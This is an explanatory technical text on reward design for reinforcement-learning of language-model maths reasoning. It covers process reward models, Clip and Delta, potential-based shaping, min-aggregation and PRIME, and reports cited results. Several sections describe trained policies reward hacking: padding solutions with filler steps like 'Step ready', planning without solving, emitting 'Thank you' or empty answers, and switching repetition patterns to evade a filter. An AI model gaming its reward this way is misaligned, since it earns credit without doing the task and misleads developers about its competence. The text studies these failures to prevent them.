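Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of reward in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, using PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on maths problems. The reward in every run included an answer checker's mark, and most runs added a learned score. They trained their process reward model on rollouts, labelling a step good if any of eight completions from it reached the correct answer. The table shows accuracy on MATH with greedy decoding, where the policy always takes the most likely token, and with sampling at a temperature of 1.

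| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Checker only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Checker and final outcome score | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Checker and raw step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Checker and normalized step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.7% | 27.1% |
| Checker and normalized step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.4% | 12.8% |
| Checker and step scores with Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
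| Checker and step scores with Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Checker and step scores with both | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Adding the outcome reward model's final score to the checker's reward made no difference. Gao, Xu and colleagues suggest that the score is redundant when training already uses the true correctness label, which the score is meant to predict. They also gave the checker five times the weight of the learned score, so a wrong answer could earn at most 1 and a correct one at least 5. The policy therefore had little to gain from raising the learned score of a wrong answer. The result doesn't show that an outcome score is safe as the only reward. It can be useful in that role, at least briefly, since Uesato and colleagues improved their policies by fine-tuning on the solutions that an outcome model ranked highest.

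Rewarding the policy with raw step scores, by contrast, left it far worse than before training. A value is a forecast of the final reward, so adding up the values after each step counts that reward many times. Ten steps that score 0.7 each earn more in total (7.0) than five steps that score 0.8 each (4.0). The policy can therefore earn more by adding steps, even if they lower its chance of success. Scores from a model trained to judge whether steps are correct cause the same problem, because a pointless step can still be correct.

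The trained policy padded its solutions with short steps, some only a single word or an emoji. In one example, it wrote five sensible steps that scored between 0.93 and 0.98, then added steps such as "Step ready", which scored 0.12. The extra steps scored low, but each one still increased the total, which reached 146.

Dividing the total by the number of steps, or subtracting a fixed penalty per step, didn't remove the incentive to pad. In the team's tests on artificial solutions, repeating the last sentence often enough still earned more than the original solution. Their Clip method subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so adding steps can't raise the total. With a threshold of 0.8, ten steps at 0.7 earn −1.0 and five steps at 0.8 earn 0.

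### Paying for changes in value

Another way to stop padding is to reward each step with the change in value it brings. All the intermediate values then cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big] = V(s_T)-V(s_0).$$

If both solutions in the example start from a value of 0.5, the ten-step one ends at 0.7 and earns a total reward of 0.2, while the five-step one ends at 0.8 and earns 0.3. A step that leaves the value unchanged earns nothing, and steps that lower the value and then restore it earn nothing in total.

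The starting value $V(s_0)$ is the same for every solution to a problem, so this total ranks solutions exactly as the final score alone would. The policy can't increase its reward by padding a solution, but it can still do so by ending on an answer that the model scores too high.

Potential-based shaping removes this second incentive as well. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). They keep the true reward and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for each move from state $s$ to state $s'$, where the potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the effect on the total reward $G$ of an episode with $T$ steps:

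$$G' = G + \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The policy doesn't control the starting state, so the last term is the same for every policy, and the best policy stays the same if the middle term disappears. In an endless task, the middle term disappears when γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that in a task that ends, the potential must be zero in every final state. The potential must also depend only on the state. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a later method that turns any reward into a potential that also depends on the action, and reports that this can change the best policy. The original theorem includes a partial converse, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates. Without further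 knowledge of the task, no other reward added to individual moves is guaranteed to preserve the best policy, apart from rescaling the reward or shifting it by a constant.

To apply this to a language model, a developer can use the reward model's score as the potential of each unfinished solution and set the potential to zero once the solution ends. If the score is 0.5 at the start and 0.9 just before the end, and the answer is wrong, the steps before the last one together earn 0.4 and the last one earns 0 − 0.9, for a total of −0.5. Every wrong solution to this problem earns −0.5 and every correct one earns +0.5, however inaccurate the scores in between are.

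This safety limits what the scores can contribute. If each step gets credit for all the rewards that follow it, the step after prefix $s_t$ gets $R - V(s_t)$, which is the critic's advantage at λ = 1, so the scores are only a baseline. They affect which steps get credit only if the developer counts just the next reward or two, and then their errors bias the update as a critic's do at low λ.

The Delta method of Gao, Xu and colleagues looks like shaping but has the opposite sign, because it rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. When the rewards are summed from any step onward, the later scores cancel, leaving that step's score plus the checker's mark. Subtracting the previous step's score from this sum wouldn't change the average update, because that score depends only on the prefix. Delta therefore works like a mixture of the two extremes, adding the one-step change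 in score (λ = 0) to the final mark (λ = 1). It stops padding, because a pointless step that scores 0.12 after one that scored 0.93 gets a negative change. But an overrated step keeps its credit even if the solution fails, so Delta lacks shaping's guarantee.

The gains were small. The team trained six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and compared using both Clip and Delta against using the checker alone. On MATH, the step scores changed greedy accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 points and raised sampled accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

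### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) changed how the step scores are combined in training. It judges each answer by its worst step, as developers often do when they use a process reward model to pick among finished answers. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get zero. Under this rule, an answer with ten steps at 0.7 totals 0.7, less than the 0.8 for an answer with five steps at 0.8, and adding a step can never raise the total.

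They trained a process reward model on PRM800K, the set of human step labels, and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems. With summed scores, training collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five sets of maths problems had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. With the minimum score, training was stable for more than 200 steps. However, when the step scores were the only reward, the policy began to exploit them at around training step 270, and the learned reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply.

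The policies exploited the scores in three ways. With summed scores, they learned to plan without solving anything, because the planning steps scored well and the attempts at a solution often contained mistakes. With a baseline that penalized solutions with more steps, they wrote everything as one very long step. With the minimum score, they eventually wrote things like "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this last failure to the reward model scoring each step without any input showing that nothing would follow. Using the minimum probably contributed too, because a solution with fewer steps has fewer chances of a low score.

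An outcome reward model should be less vulnerable to the empty answer, provided it computes its score after the end marker. An empty answer never succeeds, so the correct value at that point is zero. But training data from an ordinary policy would contain few empty answers for the model to learn this from.

The table shows accuracy after training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the minimum. In the mixed run, the checker had the true answers to only a tenth of the problems.

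| Reward | Average of five sets | Average without AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.5% | 37.5% |
| Step scores only | 48.3% | 45.4% |
| Checker only | 48.3% | 45.3% |
| Step scores and some checking | 53.3% | 46.0% |

The paper reports an average of 49.3% for step scores alone, but the five results it lists average 48.3%. Almost all the advantage of the mixed reward comes from AMC 2023, where it reached 82.5% and the other two rewards reached 60.0%. With two other starting models, the mixed reward was 2.0 and 2.7 points ahead of the better single reward. All these figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which favours the runs with step scores alone because it ignores their later collapse. The gain in speed is clearer, as runs with step scores needed about 30% as many training steps as runs with the checker alone to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

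### Drift and PRIME

A reward model that works at the start of training can become misleading later, because it still predicts success for the policy that generated its training data, while the policy being trained changes. In the algebra example, the frozen model still scored factorising higher after the policy had become better at expanding the brackets, so rewarding the change in score would push the policy toward the worse route. The policy also starts to write kinds of text that were not in the model's training data, and training favours those that the model scores too highly.

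*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) reports this decline. Cui, Yuan and colleagues regularly tested how well a frozen reward model could tell the policy's correct solutions from its wrong ones. Its accuracy started high and gradually fell during training, while the accuracy of reward models updated on the policy's latest solutions rose. Their method, PRIME, relies on such updates, which need only the final marks the checker has already produced.

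PRIME's reward model is itself a language model $\pi_\phi$, which starts as a copy of a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reward for a token is

$$r_\phi(a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Here β is only a scale factor, set to 0.05. If $\pi_\phi$ gives a token twice the probability that the reference model does, the token's reward is about 0.035. A solution's score is the sum of its token rewards. Training passes this score through the logistic function and compares the result with the final mark using cross-entropy. The formula comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which calls the reward an implicit process reward because it needs no step labels.

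Each round of PRIME works as follows:

1. Sample four solutions to each of 256 problems and mark them with the checker.
2. Drop the problems that the policy finds too easy or too hard.
3. Compute the token rewards and update the reward model on the new marks.
4. Credit each token with the checker's mark plus the sum of the token rewards from there on, each compared with the average for the other solutions to the problem.
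5. Update the policy with PPO's clipped loss.

In an ideal case, the token rewards have a simple relation to values. Suppose the solutions come from the reference model, as they do at the start, and there are unlimited samples. The loss is then lowest when $\pi_\phi$ writes only the correct solutions, in their original proportions. By Bayes' rule, a token's reward becomes

$$r_\phi(a_t) = \beta \log \frac{V(s_{t+1})}{V(s_t)}.$$

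In the algebra example, the policy expands the brackets in 75% of all solutions but in 60% of the correct ones. Expanding therefore earns 0.05 × log(0.60/0.75) = −0.011, and factorising earns 0.05 × log(0.40/0.25) = +0.023. These rewards have the same signs as the true advantages. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that the formula no longer gives the exact reward when the environment responds randomly, as it may when a model uses tools, because extra value terms don't cancel.

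Cui and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model that they had fine-tuned on worked solutions. After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven sets of maths and programming problems. The paper gives an average of 36.9% for training with the checker alone, but the seven results it lists average 38.1%, so the advantage is about 3 points instead of 4. PRIME needed 40% as many steps to reach the same share of correct answers in training, and although each step took 28% longer, it was about twice as fast overall. In a longer run of 800 steps, it stayed ahead by 3.7%, which suggests that the benefit isn't only speed. A reward model that started from the policy's own weights did better than one first trained on 500,000 extra solutions.

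It is less clear that the benefit comes from rewarding individual tokens. Let $v_t$ be the sum of the token rewards before token $t$, and $v_{\text{end}}$ the sum for the whole solution. Cui and colleagues compared two ways of using the same kind of model. As a baseline, it gave each token a credit of $R - v_t$. As a source of rewards, it gave $R + v_{\text{end}} - v_t$, which worked much better. They conclude that such models are better as rewards than as value functions. But the two formulas differ only by $v_{\text{end}}$, which is the same for every token of a solution. Subtracting $v_t$ doesn't affect the update on average, because $v_t$ depends only on the prefix. The improvement therefore came from adding $v_{\text{end}}$ as a second reward for the whole solution. PRIME also lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping, because it leaves the model's final score in the total, and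 it depends on the reward model's updates to keep that score accurate.

### Training the implicit reward at every prefix

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, argue that PRIME's loss leaves the token rewards poorly determined because it constrains only their total for each solution, which can be divided among the tokens in many ways. With unlimited data, the totals for all possible solutions would also determine the token rewards, because the probabilities of the next tokens must add up to 1. With only a few solutions per problem, the rewards may reflect formatting or other features that happen to correlate with success. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) also reports that such rewards can fit the training data well but often generalize poorly.

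To fix this, they copy the final mark to every prefix, as in an ordinary outcome reward model. A prefix's score is the average reward of its tokens, passed through the logistic function. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, this raised a 0.6-billion-parameter model's result from 25.4 to 39.1 and an 8-billion-parameter model's from 42.2 to 45.6. The prefix scores aren't calibrated probabilities, because the team trained on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions and added a margin to push the two groups' scores apart.

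They then trained policies with the checker and these rewards, updating the reward model as they went. Another version also gave credit to likely tokens that the policy hadn't sampled. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of maths problems.

| Policy | Before | Checker only | PRIME | New rewards | New rewards, unsampled tokens too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.6% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 16.3% | 16.7% |
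| Qwen3-8B | 28.7% | 33.5% | 34.4% | 36.3% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.6% | 4.2% | 3.9% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3% | 9.8% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 10.3% |

PRIME's advantage over the checker alone was smaller than in the original paper, and on the Llama models PRIME did slightly worse. The new rewards did better than both in all four cases, but only the Qwen models gained more than half a point over the checker.

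The method also partly brings back the problem of summed values. The reward model is trained on the average token reward, but the policy is rewarded for changes in the total. If the average stays at 0.2, the total grows by 0.2 with every token even though the predicted success doesn't change. Gao, Chen and colleagues standardize the rewards across the solutions to each problem, which removes the part that all tokens share.

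### When fitting the reward first fails

Updating the reward model on fresh outcomes doesn't always correct it. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, construct a task where a learner refits its reward model after every attempt and still never finds the best policy. The task has two steps, and only the choice at the second step matters. The learner sees only the total reward and considers two possible explanations:

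| | First step | Second step, action A | Second step, action B | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Alternative | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Suppose the learner starts with the alternative. It chooses B, expecting 0.39, and gets exactly that, so it keeps the alternative and chooses B again. Only trying A would reveal the mistake. The learner has no reason to try A under the fitted model, so its policy stays 0.01 below the best one forever.

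Their own algorithm chooses the reward model and the value function together, favouring combinations that fit the data and predict a high total reward. The true rewards also fit everything the learner has seen and give a total of 0.40, so the learner eventually tries A. The proof of failure assumes that the learner breaks ties between equally good fits the wrong way and never acts at random. A language model samples its tokens, so it would occasionally try A. But if it almost never writes the better approach, it could in practice stay stuck for a very long time.

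The same paper proves a lower bound on the number of attempts needed to learn from outcomes alone. In the task used for the proof, the first reward rises as the learner's choice gets closer to a hidden direction in $d$ dimensions, and the second reward falls by the same amount, so the total is flat unless the choice is almost exactly right. A learner that sees each step's reward can use the first one to find the direction, and needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. If it sees only the total, it usually can't tell which choices are closer, and the number of attempts grows exponentially with $d$.

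This gap doesn't arise in every task. Chen and colleagues also prove that outcomes are almost as informative as step rewards when a single fixed dataset can cover the situations that any policy would reach. In maths problems marked right or wrong, every step before the last has a true reward of zero, so no step rewards are lost by seeing only the outcome. Any further information about the steps would have to come from another source, such as human step labels.

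### What a learned score adds to a checker

When a checker can grade every problem, learned scores have so far mainly sped up training, with modest gains in final accuracy. The case for them is stronger when true answers are scarce. In the mixed run by Cheng and colleagues, for example, step scores guided training on the 90% of problems that had no answer key.

A learned score can also assess what a checker misses. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists correct answers reached through incorrect logic among the reported forms of reward hacking, and a checker that reads only the final answer gives these answers full reward. One way to use a learned score is to grant it only when the answer passes the check. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes Posterior-GRPO, a method for programming tasks that makes the reward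 for reasoning depend on the result of running the code. A policy then can't earn that reward with plausible reasoning and a broken program.

The combination can still fail. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a mixed run, training collapsed at step 365. A few steps earlier, the policy had begun to write long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer. The checker accepted them, and the process reward model's training data contained no such repetition. Scoring these solutions zero helped little, because the policy shifted to kinds of repetition that the team's filter didn't detect.

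*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that developers should judge a reward model by the policy trained with it. Cheng and colleagues' results support this. Their process reward model scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the best earlier result they cite, but the policy trained on its summed scores collapsed within 25 steps.
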